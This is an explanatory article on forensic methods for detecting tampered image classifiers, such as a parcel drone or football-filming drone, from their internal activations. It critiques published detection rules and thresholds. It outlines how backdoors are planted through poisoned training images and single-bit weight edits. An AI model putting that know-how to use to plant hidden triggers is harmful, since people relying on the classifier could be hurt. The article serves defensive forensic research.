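# Detecting Tampering in Image Classifiers from Their Internal Activations

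## What an investigator looks at, and what counts as tampering

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Many classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights that training adjusts using labelled pictures. Someone can change what such a network reacts to by retraining it on slightly different pictures, and the altered network may still pass the usual test, which counts how many labelled pictures it classifies correctly. Investigators who suspect such a change can compare the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer for different images.

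In a fictitious case, a delivery drone releases its parcel when a classifier labels its camera feed "helipad", and one day the parcel lands on a person. In *Towards AI forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2023) used a scenario of this kind to test methods of investigation. In an earlier preprint of the study, also titled *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) wrote that they knew of no publicly disclosed AI system that someone had built or altered to do harm in this way.

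### One image through a small network

For the parcel drone, Schneider and Breitinger trained a small convolutional network, a kind of neural network that processes an image in layers, each working on the output of the one before. It had nine convolutional layers and one final layer. Its input was a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, made up of three grids of brightness values, one each for red, green and blue.

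The first layer has 32 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here 3 by 3 for each of the three colours, or 27 in total. The network slides each filter over the image, and at every position it multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The resulting grid of sums is the filter's feature map, or channel.

Ignoring colour, suppose a filter has weights of +1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right. On a patch with brightness 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, the sum is 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 2.4. The mirror image of that patch gives −2.4, and an even grey patch gives 0. Batch normalisation then rescales the sums by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, both stored from training, and applying a learned scale and shift. With a stored mean of 0.4, a standard deviation of 0.8 and no further scale or shift, the three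 sums become 2.5, −3.5 and −0.5. Finally, ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero, leaving 2.5, 0 and 0. The filter now picks out edges with light on the left and dark on the right. *Transfer Learning with Deep Convolutional Neural Network (CNN) for Pneumonia Detection*, a 2020 paper on chest X-rays, describes a first-layer channel like this, positive on light-to-dark edges and negative on the reverse.

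The 2.5 is an activation, the number that a neuron, one computing unit of the network, outputs for a given image. In a convolutional layer, researchers use "neuron" for either a whole channel or a single position in its feature map. Schneider and Breitinger count each position as a neuron, because an investigator who reads raw memory may not know where one feature map ends and the next begins.

Between some of the convolutional layers the network shrinks its feature maps by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 square. By the end, 512 neurons feed the final layer. They form the penultimate layer, the last hidden layer before the class scores. The score of class *c* is

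s_c = b_c + Σ_j w_cj · a_j

where a_j is the activation of penultimate neuron *j*, w_cj is the weight that connects it to class *c*, and b_c is a constant. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k), and the drone acts on the largest. Whatever makes a face come out as "helipad" in this network therefore has to pass through those 512 numbers or the weights attached to them, which is why investigators pay the penultimate layer so much attention.

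Early layers respond to edges and colours partly because each neuron covers so little of the image. A first-layer neuron covers nine pixels, which can show little more than an edge or a contrast of colour. Later neurons combine the outputs of earlier ones, so they draw on more of the image. Given this network's filter and pooling sizes, one position in the third convolutional layer depends on 12 by 12 pixels, and one in the fifth on 30 by 30, nearly the whole image. Training also contributes to the difference between layers. The class scores are weighted sums of penultimate activations, so training reduces error by making those activations differ between classes, whereas edges are useful for every class. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports oriented edges and opposing colours in first-layer filters regardless of the architecture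 or training data. For later layers, *Sensory Optimization* (2019) shows visualisations of channels in the network GoogLeNet that seem to respond to pointy dog snouts, the tops of screws and bunches of fruit.

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that neurons in late hidden layers often mix very different concepts, and that only the units of the final layer came close to representing one class each. A late hidden neuron that responds to helipads may therefore also respond to something unrelated, even if no one has tampered with the network.

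### Five kinds of tampering

Tampering is a deliberate change to a classifier or its training data that makes the classifier give outputs its proper specification rules out. The tamperer can be the drone's owner.

In replacement tampering, the attacker replaces the legitimate images in a class with others, for example swapping photographs of helipads for photographs of the victim. In enhancement tampering, the attacker keeps the helipad images and adds photographs of the victim, so the drone still delivers parcels as it should. Schneider and Breitinger compared the two on CIFAR-100, a public collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using randomly chosen classes to represent the helipad and the victim. They trained 30 networks for each condition and tested them partly on images from held-back classes, including one related to the attacker's class.

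| Training data | Error over all classes | Error on legitimate images of the "helipad" class | Share of victim-like images that did not trigger a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 44.3% | 40.1% | 99.1% |
| Replacement | 43.8% | 99.3% | 40.3% |
| Enhancement | 44.0% | 42.1% | 43.2% |

Tampering hardly changes overall error, because only about 1% of the training data differs. Checking error class by class reveals replacement immediately, but it doesn't reveal enhancement, which shows up only when the network is tested on the right sort of picture. An investigator has to guess what sort that is. The networks were weak, misclassifying more than 40% of images. Error on the class at issue also varied widely between untampered networks, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, but not enough to hide a 99% failure rate.

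A backdoor makes a network produce the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. The trigger is a pattern or object that the attacker can add to the scene at will. Usually, the attacker plants the backdoor by adding a small patch to a few training images and relabelling them, a method that *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces to a 2019 attack called BadNets. Training images altered or mislabelled for such a purpose are called poisoned images. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, built thousands of networks with backdoors for detection teams to find. In its early rounds, the trigger was a coloured polygon on or near a traffic sign. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes variants that worked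 only on one class of sign, in one part of the picture, or in one colour.

The difference between a backdoor and enhancement tampering is small when the trigger is something natural, such as a pair of glasses. It still matters in practice, because if the drone drops its parcel on anyone who wears a certain badge, photographs of the victim without the badge will produce ordinary outputs.

An attacker can tamper with a classifier by editing its weights directly. This needs no poisoned images, so a search of the training data would not reveal it. In 2020 Schneider and Breitinger mentioned such editing as possible "in theory", for instance by copying weights from another network. Abbasi and colleagues list several attacks that do it, including ONEFLIP (2025), which can implant a backdoor by changing a single bit of a stored weight.

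Finally, someone can replace the whole model, for example by swapping the drone's model file during a software update. According to *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave behind, established forensic techniques can establish whether this happened from the software packages and deployment records. A checksum (a short fingerprint computed from a file) shows whether the file on the drone differs from the maker's copy, but not what the new network reacts to.

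### Innocent look-alikes

Legitimate retraining also changes weights and activations. A manufacturer who adds photographs of snow-covered helipads to the training data, for example, ships a different network without tampering with it. The size of the difference doesn't help much in identifying tampering, because a backdoor can change the weights less than harmless differences in training do. Reese and colleagues report that networks trained from scratch, each from its own random starting point, ended up with very different weights, while pre-trained networks drifted only slightly when the evaluators put a backdoor into them.

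Biased training data produces reactions that no one planned. If nearly every picture of a cow has grass in it, the network may come to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans" and warn that an attacker can exploit them much like planted ones.

A classifier can also fail through ordinary error, as when a drone misreads the ground because its owner flew it in a snowstorm. Such errors caused practical problems in TrojAI because a network that consistently misclassifies one class looks much like a network with a backdoor. The teams had to design filters for false alarms, which were often just bad classification. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, ask investigators to include among the possible causes a null hypothesis that the model worked as built and did harm without any attack.

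An adversarial image attacks a classifier without changing the network. The attacker searches for a pattern that an untouched classifier happens to misread, prints it on a sticker, and puts the sticker where the parcel should fall. From the outside, this can look the same as a backdoor, because in both cases a patch in the picture changes the classifier's answer. But a backdoor is put into the network during training, whereas the attacker finds an adversarial pattern afterwards, in a network that nobody has poisoned. TrojAI's evaluators tried to make the two easier to tell apart by making their networks as resistant to adversarial images as was reasonable, but Reese and colleagues concede that the confusion persisted.

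Intent separates tampering from several of these cases, and it is the hardest part to determine from a network. According to Staeves and colleagues, investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether someone introduced a property deliberately or it emerged by accident.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

An investigator with white-box access can see the code, the weights and the activations of every neuron for any image. They can also compute gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Some analysis methods depend on these gradients. Black-box access gives only outputs, meaning a class label and sometimes the scores.

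Grey-box access lies in between and gives some internal values without the code or the gradients. Schneider and Breitinger imagine a seized drone whose memory the investigator can watch while feeding it pictures, though watching the memory is itself a technical problem. They assume that each picture yields values from three neighbouring layers, mixed together in an unknown but fixed order. The investigator can then follow one value across thousands of images without knowing exactly where in the network it sits. In their 2020 preprint, they assumed even less access, and the grey-box investigator could see only whether each value was zero.

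The term "grey-box" is not standard. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for an investigator who has logs, prompts and configuration files but nothing from inside the model. They class the study of activations as white-box work, so such an investigator could not use any method that compares activations.

### Three questions to keep apart

Schneider and Breitinger say the ultimate questions are whether the AI system caused the incident, and why. For the drone, it helps to split these into three narrower questions: whether someone changed the network, whether the network responds to a person where it should respond to a helipad, and whether that response caused the drop.

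A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. The update with snow-covered helipads changed the network without giving it a new reaction to people. A drone that has to keep clear of people may well contain neurons that respond strongly to them, even if nobody tampered with it. A drone with a tampered network can still lose its parcel because a latch broke, so showing that the tampering caused the loss requires evidence from the flight itself. In what Schneider and Breitinger call a logic-based attack, the attacker leaves the network unchanged and reprograms the surrounding software to check each picture for the victim first. The classifier handles everything else as before, so its activations would look normal.

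According to Staeves and colleagues, established techniques can show whether someone replaced a model during deployment and which actions a system performed, but no techniques yet exist for working out what a model is meant to do or tying an action to the input that triggered it. They advise investigators to begin with documents, audits and version histories, and often to treat the model itself as a last resort. However, an owner who retrained a drone at home may have kept no records. Schneider and Breitinger are more hopeful about examining the inside of a network, because its regular layers make the flow of computation easier to follow than that of ordinary software. But an investigator who can trace how a network computes its numbers may still not know what they represent.

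## Testing whether a network was trained to recognise a particular class

An investigator who has photographs of the person the parcel drone hit may want to know whether the network learned to recognise people of that sort. The training images would show this, and copies can survive in unexpected places. Staeves and colleagues suggest looking at the companies that sold or labelled the images, the access logs of storage servers, and the traces that a program leaves in the operating system when it runs. If the search finds nothing, the investigator has to infer from the network itself what it was trained on.

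Schneider and Breitinger proposed a way to test whether a network was trained to recognise a particular class in a 2023 journal study. Their general experiment tests whether average activations reveal which classes a network learned. The study investigates two specific cases, a parcel drone and a drone that films football, by looking at the pictures that activate each neuron most. The parcel-drone experiment also uses a variant of the average-activation calculation.

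### The characteristic-feature rule

Training makes penultimate-layer activations differ between classes, so if the network learned a class, some neurons should respond much more strongly to that class than to images in general. A class that was absent from training has no such neurons. Its images still activate the network because they share edges, colours and shapes with the learned classes, but these activations tend to be moderate rather than high.

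Write M_j(D) for the mean activation of neuron *j* over a set of images *D*. The neuron is a characteristic feature of *D* if

M_j(D) > M_j(all) + 1.5 · sd_j(all)

where M_j(all) and sd_j(all) are the mean and standard deviation of that neuron's activation over all the images in the investigation. The number of neurons that pass is N(D). Schneider and Breitinger conclude that *D* was not in the training data if

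N(D) + 1.5 · sd(N) < mean(N)

where the mean and standard deviation run over the counts for the different image sets. In words, *D* has unusually few characteristic features.

The numbers in the following table are invented. They show four neurons and three classes out of ten, all ten the same size.

| Neuron | Mean over all ten classes | Standard deviation | Cut-off | Mean for "helipad" | Mean for "car park" | Mean for "person" |
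|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 | **1.20** | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.65 | **0.80** | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | **0.95** | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.60 | **1.15** | 0.95 |

Neurons 1 and 2 are characteristic of helipads, and neurons 3 and 4 of car parks. No neuron is characteristic of pictures of people. Neuron 4 comes closest, with a high mean of 0.95 for these pictures, but it responds fairly strongly to everything, and 0.95 is only about 1.1 standard deviations above its overall mean.

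Four neurons are too few for the second formula, so suppose that in the full layer of 512 neurons nine classes have 40 characteristic features each and "person" has 5. The mean count is 36.5 and the standard deviation is 10.5, which puts the cut-off at 36.5 − 15.75 = 20.75. Only "person" falls below it, so the investigator would conclude that the network had not learned to recognise people.

The toy example uses ten classes because the rule could never work with three. Suppose *D* makes up a fraction *p* of all the images. A neuron singles out *D* most sharply if it gives the same value *v* for every image in *D* and zero for every other image. Its overall mean is then *pv*, its standard deviation is *v*√(p(1 − p)), and its mean for *D* is √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the overall mean. For three equal classes that comes to 1.41, which is below the rule's threshold of 1.5, so no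 neuron can qualify. For ten it comes to 3. The rule can only pick out a set that makes up less than about 31% of the images, so whether it picks out photographs of the victim depends partly on which other photographs the investigator includes.

The comparison of counts has the same limitation. Suppose four of the ten sets were absent from training and have 5 characteristic features each, while the other six have 40 each. The mean count is then 26, the standard deviation is about 17, and the cut-off is just above zero, so the rule does not flag any of the four as absent. This matters in a real case because most of the pictures an investigator can collect will probably show things the drone never trained on. Schneider and Breitinger describe comparing against sets known to be in the training data, or very similar to such sets. Averaging over only those sets would avoid the problem, but the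 investigator would already need to know some of the training classes.

### Leaving out one class at a time

Schneider and Breitinger tested the rule on two public image collections with ten classes each. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and Fashion-MNIST consists of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. They trained two kinds of network. VGG-11 is a plain stack of layers, like the parcel drone's network. ResNet-10 has shortcuts that carry the input of some layers past them and add it to their output. For each class, they trained three networks of each kind on the other nine classes, then applied the rule to pictures of all ten.

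The rule succeeded with a network only if it flagged the omitted class and cleared the other nine.

| Network | Images | Share of images the network classified correctly | Share of networks for which the rule succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| VGG-11 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.93 | 0.7 |

Picking a class at random would succeed one time in ten, so these results are good, at least for small networks from 2023 or earlier. Each row covers 30 networks, three for each of the ten omitted classes, so a success rate of 0.7 means nine failures. Even 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

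Schneider and Breitinger don't separate the two ways in which the rule can fail, so either could account for most of the 0.7. The difference matters greatly in an investigation. If the rule doesn't flag a class that was absent from training, the investigator wrongly concludes that the drone had learned to recognise people, which incriminates its owner. If it flags a class that the network did learn, the investigator wrongly clears the owner.

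They also expect their methods to become more reliable as networks become more accurate, because accurate networks have less noise in their activations. The results in the table don't really support this. VGG-11 classified 93% of the clothing correctly and only 81% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, yet the rule did worse on clothing. Perhaps the clothing classes are too alike, so neurons for coats and pullovers also respond strongly to an omitted class of shirts. But the rule made no mistakes with ResNet-10 on the same pictures, so similarity between classes can't be the whole explanation.

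The test was easier than the parcel-drone case in one respect, because every class was either missing from training or present under its own label. A drone with enhancement tampering learned to recognise the victim under the label "helipad", and an honest drone may have learned to recognise people as part of a broad class of obstacles. Schneider and Breitinger don't want the broad class to count as training to recognise humans. No network in this experiment had seen one kind of picture under another kind's label, so it is unclear how many characteristic features people would have in either drone.

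### Finding out whether a class is missing

Testing the drone with photographs of people does not reveal what else it reacts to. If its owner trained it to drop parcels on red cars and the investigator has no pictures of red cars, every set of images may look normal. Schneider and Breitinger therefore tried to detect when an investigator's collection lacks a class that the network learned.

Neurons that respond mainly to the missing class should have low activations for every image in the collection. For each neuron, the investigator computes its mean activation on each image set and keeps the largest mean. If that value is below a threshold, which Schneider and Breitinger call c₃, the neuron counts as non-activated. If more than three neurons are non-activated, the investigator concludes that at least one class is missing from the collection. The test allows for three because some neurons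 hardly respond to anything.

They tested this on the networks that had learned nine classes, using a collection that contained either all nine or only eight of them. The method had to report a gap when a class was missing and no gap when the collection was complete. They tried two values of c₃.

| Network and images | Accuracy with c₃ = 0.025 | Accuracy with c₃ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
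| ResNet-10, Fashion-MNIST | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| VGG-11, Fashion-MNIST | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Doubling the threshold raised accuracy from 0.13 to 0.92 for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, and lowered it from 0.87 to 0.33 for ResNet-10 on Fashion-MNIST.

The choice of c₃ also affects which kind of mistake the method makes, because raising c₃ can only add neurons to the non-activated group. If the method was right about a VGG-11 network at 0.05, the network had at most three non-activated neurons with the complete collection, so it also had at most three at 0.025. If the method failed at 0.025, it must therefore have overlooked a gap. For ResNet-10 on clothing, a gap that the method found at 0.025 is still there at 0.05, so where the method went from right to wrong, it must have raised a false alarm about a complete collection. An investigator who picks the wrong threshold may overlook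 the red cars in one drone and look for a non-existent class in another.

### Why a threshold read off a plot is weak evidence

Schneider and Breitinger chose their thresholds by looking at plots of mean activations. For the characteristic-feature rule, they suggest raising the multiplier until only neurons with clearly large means count as characteristic, and they point out that this uses no information about the disputed class. A multiplier of 1.5 worked reasonably well for both kinds of network and both collections.

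No single value of c₃ did as well. Averaged over the four rows, accuracy is 0.59 with a threshold of 0.025 and 0.76 with 0.05. Choosing the better threshold for each row gives 0.90, but that requires already knowing the right answers.

Part of the problem is that c₃ is an absolute number, but the absolute size of an activation has no fixed meaning. Suppose someone multiplies the learned scale and shift that feed the penultimate neurons by ten, and divides all the weights from those neurons to the class scores by ten. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so every activation becomes ten times as large, while the class scores stay the same for every picture. A neuron whose largest mean was 0.01 now has 0.1, which is above both thresholds, so the test for a missing class can give a different result. The characteristic-feature rule gives the same result for both networks because its multiplier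 counts each neuron's standard deviations, which grow in proportion to the means.

In a new case, the investigator has one suspect network and does not know all the classes it was trained on. Schneider and Breitinger describe a way to calibrate c₃ even so. The investigator withholds a class they do have and looks at the neurons with the lowest activations. If the withheld class would have activated most of them, the collection was probably complete before that class was withheld. If it would have activated fewer than half, many other neurons already had low activations, and another class is probably missing.

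This is better than copying 0.05 from the study, but it assumes that the unknown class occupies about as many neurons as the known one. The examiner also has to decide where "very low" begins on the plot, and two careful examiners may disagree. An examiner who has already seen where the disputed class falls may also be biased. In the invented table above, lowering the multiplier from 1.5 to 1 gives "person" its first characteristic neuron.

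To measure how often a threshold gives a wrong conclusion, researchers would have to fix it in advance and then test it on networks whose training they know and which they did not use to choose it. Schneider and Breitinger report no such test. In 2026, Dehghantanha and Homayoun still called the field's methods and tools immature relative to the stakes.

### What accuracy reveals about the parcel drone

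In the parcel-drone experiment, checking the error on each class revealed replacement tampering but not enhancement. Replacement removes every training picture of a helipad labelled "helipad", so the network's error on helipads was 0.99, about the same as random guessing among its 97 classes. This shows that the network is abnormal, but not which pictures replaced the helipads.

After enhancement, the network still links helipads to their label. A class score is a weighted sum of many activations, so it can draw on two separate groups of neurons, such as one that responds to helipads and another that responds to faces. Adding the second group need not disturb the first. The rise in error from 0.40 to 0.42 is tiny compared with the variation between networks. Even averages over 30 networks are too uncertain to distinguish the two values (the standard error of the difference is about 0.045),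 so an investigator with one drone could not detect the rise.

Schneider and Breitinger assume that an investigator looking for pictures that would expose enhancement has many sets of unlabelled pictures and doesn't know which of them, if any, resembles the attacker's target. They reduce the task to three sets: one that resembles the legitimate images, one that resembles the attacker's images, and one unrelated to both. In the drone example, these are helipad-like, victim-like and unrelated pictures.

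CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 categories, and classes in the same category counted as similar. The category "people", for instance, contains babies, boys, girls, men and women. If the attacker had trained the network on men, the victim-like set might consist of images of women. All three sets were held back from training.

### Sorting the pictures by class rank

The investigator begins by removing the unrelated pictures. They run each set through the network, count how many pictures receive each label, and sort the labels from most to least frequent. The position of "helipad" in that list is its rank. Suppose the network labels 100 pictures of women as "girl" 31 times, "boy" 24 times, "baby" 18 times and "helipad" 11 times, with the rest scattered over other classes. "Helipad" then has rank 4, which is suspiciously high for pictures of women. This step needs only the network's outputs,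 so an investigator with black-box access can do it too.

The median rank was 2 for helipad-like pictures, 4 for victim-like pictures and 12 for unrelated pictures. With 97 classes, an unrelated set should rank near the middle, at about 48 or 49. Schneider and Breitinger attribute the high rank of the unrelated pictures to the tampering, which gave the affected class more training images than any other and made it cover two different concepts, so it attracted more unrelated pictures.

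Schneider and Breitinger report that the differences between the averages are statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but these are averages over many networks, and an investigator has only one. The standard deviations were 6.6 for the helipad-like sets, 9.6 for the victim-like sets and 17.2 for the unrelated sets, so a single unrelated set could easily rank above a victim-like one. They attribute much of this spread to the categories of CIFAR-100, which group clocks with keyboards but separate streetcars from pick-up trucks.

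They also argue that an investigator should still be able to use the method with more than three sets, because every set is still helipad-like, victim-like or unrelated. That seems too optimistic. Suppose an investigator has 200 sets, only one of them victim-like, and one in ten unrelated sets ranks fourth or better by chance. About 20 unrelated sets would then look at least as suspicious as the victim-like one.

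After enhancement tampering, about 57% of the attacker-related test pictures triggered a drop. Schneider and Breitinger mark those pictures with the same symbol as the victim-like set, but the 57% and the median rank of 4 can't both describe the same pictures, because a label given to more than half of a set always has rank 1. The 57% probably comes from new pictures of the class the attacker used, and the median rank from pictures of a related class. If so, photographs of the actual victim could reveal the tampering from the outputs alone, while photographs of similar people give a much fainter signal.

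### Comparing the neurons that two sets activate

After removing the unrelated pictures, the investigator still has to distinguish the victim-like set from the helipad-like one. Both tend to produce the label "helipad", so Schneider and Breitinger use activations. They add that activations may also help if an attacker has trained a drone to drop its parcel only when the victim is alone. If all the investigator's photographs show the victim in company, none will trigger a drop, but they may still activate the neurons that respond to the victim.

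This step uses a looser version of the characteristic-feature rule. A neuron counts as activated by a set if its mean activation for that set exceeds its overall mean by one standard deviation instead of 1.5. The investigator lists the neurons activated by public photographs of helipads, does the same for each unlabelled set, and counts the neurons that each set's list shares with the helipad list.

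In the invented table, helipads activate neurons 1 and 2 under this looser rule and people activate neuron 4, so their overlap is zero. Pictures of landing pads on ships would probably also activate neurons 1 and 2, giving an overlap of two with helipads. The helipad-like set should therefore overlap with helipads more than the victim-like set does.

The two versions of the study disagree about which set of pictures shared more neurons with the public helipad pictures. In the 2020 preprint, *AI Forensics*, the mean overlap was 2.14 neurons for the helipad-like set and 0.10 for the victim-like set. The 2023 journal version swaps these figures, and its text also describes the victim-like pictures as sharing many neurons with the public helipad pictures. The ranks and their standard deviations are identical in both versions, which suggests that only the labels changed. The journal version doesn't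 mention the change.

The preprint's assignment is almost certainly right. Both versions assume that the helipad-like set resembles the public photographs of helipads, and similar pictures should activate many of the same neurons. The preprint also reports an overlap of 0.03 for the unrelated set. If the journal's labels were correct, the helipad-like pictures would share hardly more neurons with the helipad photographs than unrelated pictures do, while pictures of people would share two. Training people and helipads under one label might make some neurons respond to both, which would raise the overlap for the victim-like set, but it wouldn't explain why the overlap for the helipad-like set should drop to nearly nothing.

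The journal article has similar slips elsewhere. Its text gives the test accuracy as about 45%, although an overall error of 0.44 means an accuracy of 56%. It also gives about 40% as the share of pictures in the affected class that were classified correctly, whereas in the table 40% is the error rate.

Because of the mix-up, an investigator who followed the journal's wording would look for the set with the larger overlap, mistake the pictures of helipads for the attacker's, and dismiss the pictures of the victim as harmless.

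With the preprint's assignment, the overlap distinguishes helipad-like pictures from victim-like ones on average, but it can't distinguish victim-like pictures (0.10) from unrelated ones (0.03), because neither resembles a helipad. That distinction depends entirely on the ranks, which vary. Two neurons is also a small number to rely on. Schneider and Breitinger give no standard deviation for the overlaps, so it is unclear how often a helipad-like set shared no neurons with the public pictures and would have been mistaken for the attacker's.

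If a set of pictures activates neurons that the public helipad pictures don't, Schneider and Breitinger take this as a sign that the set has features associated with the drop but missing from the public data. But any pictures that don't look like helipads will activate such neurons, and pictures of people will do so even in an honest drone's network. To connect neuron 4 with the drop, an investigator would need to find a large positive weight between it and the score for "helipad", but grey-box access doesn't let them read that weight directly.

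They also don't report how often the two steps together identified the right set in a single network. The ranks and overlaps seem to come only from networks with enhancement tampering, although the purpose was to decide whether a network had been tampered with in this way. In an untampered drone, one of the two sets that don't resemble helipads will still rank above the other, and an investigator who assumes that one of them is the attacker's would pick the higher-ranked one. Without figures for untampered networks, nobody can say how large a difference in rank is suspicious.

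## Reading a neuron from the images that activate it most

To count characteristic features, an investigator needs pictures already sorted into sets, such as helipads or people. If the pictures are unsorted, they can start from a neuron instead. They run every picture through the network, rank the pictures by that neuron's activation, and look for what the highest-ranked ones, called the neuron's top-activating images, have in common. If these all show people in red jackets, the neuron may respond to red jackets or to something else the pictures share.

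### A drone that films football

Schneider and Breitinger tested this method in 2023 on an imagined drone that films football matches and is supposed to keep the referee in the centre of the picture. An attacker has altered the drone to recognise one player by her jersey number and drop onto her when she is close enough to the sideline for the crash to look like an accident.

The drone first runs a standard object detector, Faster-RCNN, which draws boxes around the objects in each camera picture. A small custom classifier that the attacker trained then sorts the contents of every box that holds a person. The investigator can replace the camera feed with any picture, but can't feed a cut-out of a player directly to the classifier. They also can't rely on the classifier's output, because the attacker may have added disguise layers at the end, whose results the drone ignores.

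The pictures came from about 35 minutes of real drone footage of a public match. Schneider and Breitinger skipped 50 frames after each one they used and kept only boxes between 80 and 128 pixels tall, because smaller figures are hard to judge by eye. This gave them 2,013 labelled pictures. They trained the networks on 60% of these and gave the imagined investigator the other 40%, about 800 pictures, without labels.

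### The four steps

The investigator first must work out which activations belong to which object. A camera picture with the referee and two players produces three sets of activations in no known order. The investigator erases one player, fills the gap with plausible background, and runs the picture again. If one set disappears, it belonged to that player. If nothing changes, the drone's detector had missed her. The result is unambiguous only if the other two sets stay exactly the same, which seems doubtful when players overlap or when the erasure shifts a neighbouring bounding box by a few pixels. Schneider and Breitinger report no error rate for this step.

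The second step reduces the number of neurons to inspect. Each position in a feature map counts as a separate neuron, and neighbouring positions usually respond to the same pictures. The investigator therefore lists each position's activations on all 800 or so pictures and uses the standard k-means algorithm to sort the positions into 500 groups with similar lists. The position closest to the centre of each group represents the group. Using fewer groups would save time but make a malicious network easier to overlook.

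For each representative, the investigator then collects the six top-activating images. This gives 500 rows of six pictures.

Finally, a person looks at each row and decides whether all six pictures share something relevant to the incident. Schneider and Breitinger say that this usually takes seconds. At ten seconds a row, 500 rows would take just under an hour and a half. They also describe how a person can mistake what a neuron responds to. A neuron that responds to orange might seem to respond to a particular player because its top three images all show her wearing orange. Looking at more top images makes this mistake less likely, because other players in orange should turn up, but it takes longer and can hide real findings. For example, if only eight pictures in the collection show the victim's number, it can't appear in all ten pictures of a row.

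### Feature consistency and its unit

Schneider and Breitinger define the feature consistency of a group as

F = 100 × (number of top images that show the suspicious concept) / (number of top images)

A row in which four of the six pictures show the victim's number scores 67.

They compared clean and malicious networks on two tasks, RefTrack and AllTrack. In RefTrack, a clean network only has to separate the referee from everything else. In AllTrack, it has to sort objects into nine classes and tell several jersey numbers apart. In both tasks, the malicious network has one extra class for the victim's number. Five different numbers served as the victim's, and test accuracy was consistently above 90%. The table gives the average scores and their standard deviations.

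| Task | Layers | Clean networks | Malicious networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefTrack | Top | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 5.0 ± 1.8 |
| RefTrack | Upper | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 3.0 ± 0.7 |
| RefTrack | Lower | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| AllTrack | Top | 0.4 ± 0.4 | 1.3 ± 0.6 |
| AllTrack | Upper | 0.6 ± 0.5 | 1.3 ± 0.5 |
| AllTrack | Lower | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |

A score of 5.0 is ambiguous. Under the definition, it should be an average over groups, meaning that 5% of all top images show the victim's number. But in discussing the results, Schneider and Breitinger write that "a few percent of all features" have a consistency of 1, which suggests that every top image shows the number in 5% of the groups.

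The score is probably the percentage of groups whose top images all show the victim's number, rather than the percentage of images that show it. Suppose 3% of the investigator's pictures show the number. A neuron that ignores numbers would still have some of these pictures among its top images by chance, so if the table gave the share of images, clean networks should score about 3. They score 0.0, and so do the lower layers of the malicious RefTrack networks, which respond to little more than edges and colours. Schneider and Breitinger also describe the number 10 as "uncommon" among the top images of a clean network, rather than absent. If the score does count groups, the top layers of a malicious RefTrack network have about 25 such groups out of 500, and a clean network has none.

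This is a clear difference, and an investigator who goes through all the rows should find at least one of the 25. However, Schneider and Breitinger calculated the scores from the labels, already knowing which number the attacker had chosen. The scores don't measure how often a person looking at small, blurry pictures would reach the right conclusion. The test was also easier than a real case, because the investigator's pictures and the training pictures came from the same match. If the video ran at 25 frames a second, the frames they used were about two seconds apart, so many of the investigator's pictures were nearly identical to one in the training data.

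### Why the second task needs a reference network

The clean RefTrack networks saw jersey numbers during training, which would have helped them distinguish players from the referee. But they learned no neurons for jersey numbers, presumably because easier clues were enough. Finding such neurons in a drone that should only follow the referee is therefore suspicious in itself.

In AllTrack, a clean network must have neurons that respond to numbers, and some of these also respond to the victim's number. By the same reading of the table, its top layers have about two groups whose top images all show her number, compared with six or seven in a malicious network. A single such group is therefore not evidence of tampering. The investigator has to show that the network has more of them than a comparable clean network, which they would have to train or obtain.

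Schneider and Breitinger report that the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but it is again only a difference between averages. A suspect network with four such groups would score 0.8. That is one standard deviation above the clean average and slightly less than one below the malicious average, so the score fits either kind of network about equally well. A reference is necessary here, but it may not be enough to tell whether the network is malicious.

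### When the top images share something the neuron doesn't detect

Even a row of six pictures that all show the number 10 doesn't prove that the neuron detects the number 10. The neuron may respond to several unrelated things, as late hidden neurons often do even without tampering. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans, and shows a real neuron in DINOv2, a large image model, whose top images are similarly mixed. Researchers often attribute this mixing to the network having more concepts to represent than neurons, but *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) notes that noise during training can also produce it.

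A neuron's top six images may not reveal a second concept that it responds to. Suppose a neuron in the parcel drone's classifier has activations between 4.2 and 5.0 for ten pictures of helipads and about 4.0 for pictures of the victim. The top six images are all helipads, so the investigator judges the neuron harmless. Bağcı and colleagues point out that viewing more top images covers a wider range of activations and may reveal more of a neuron's concepts.

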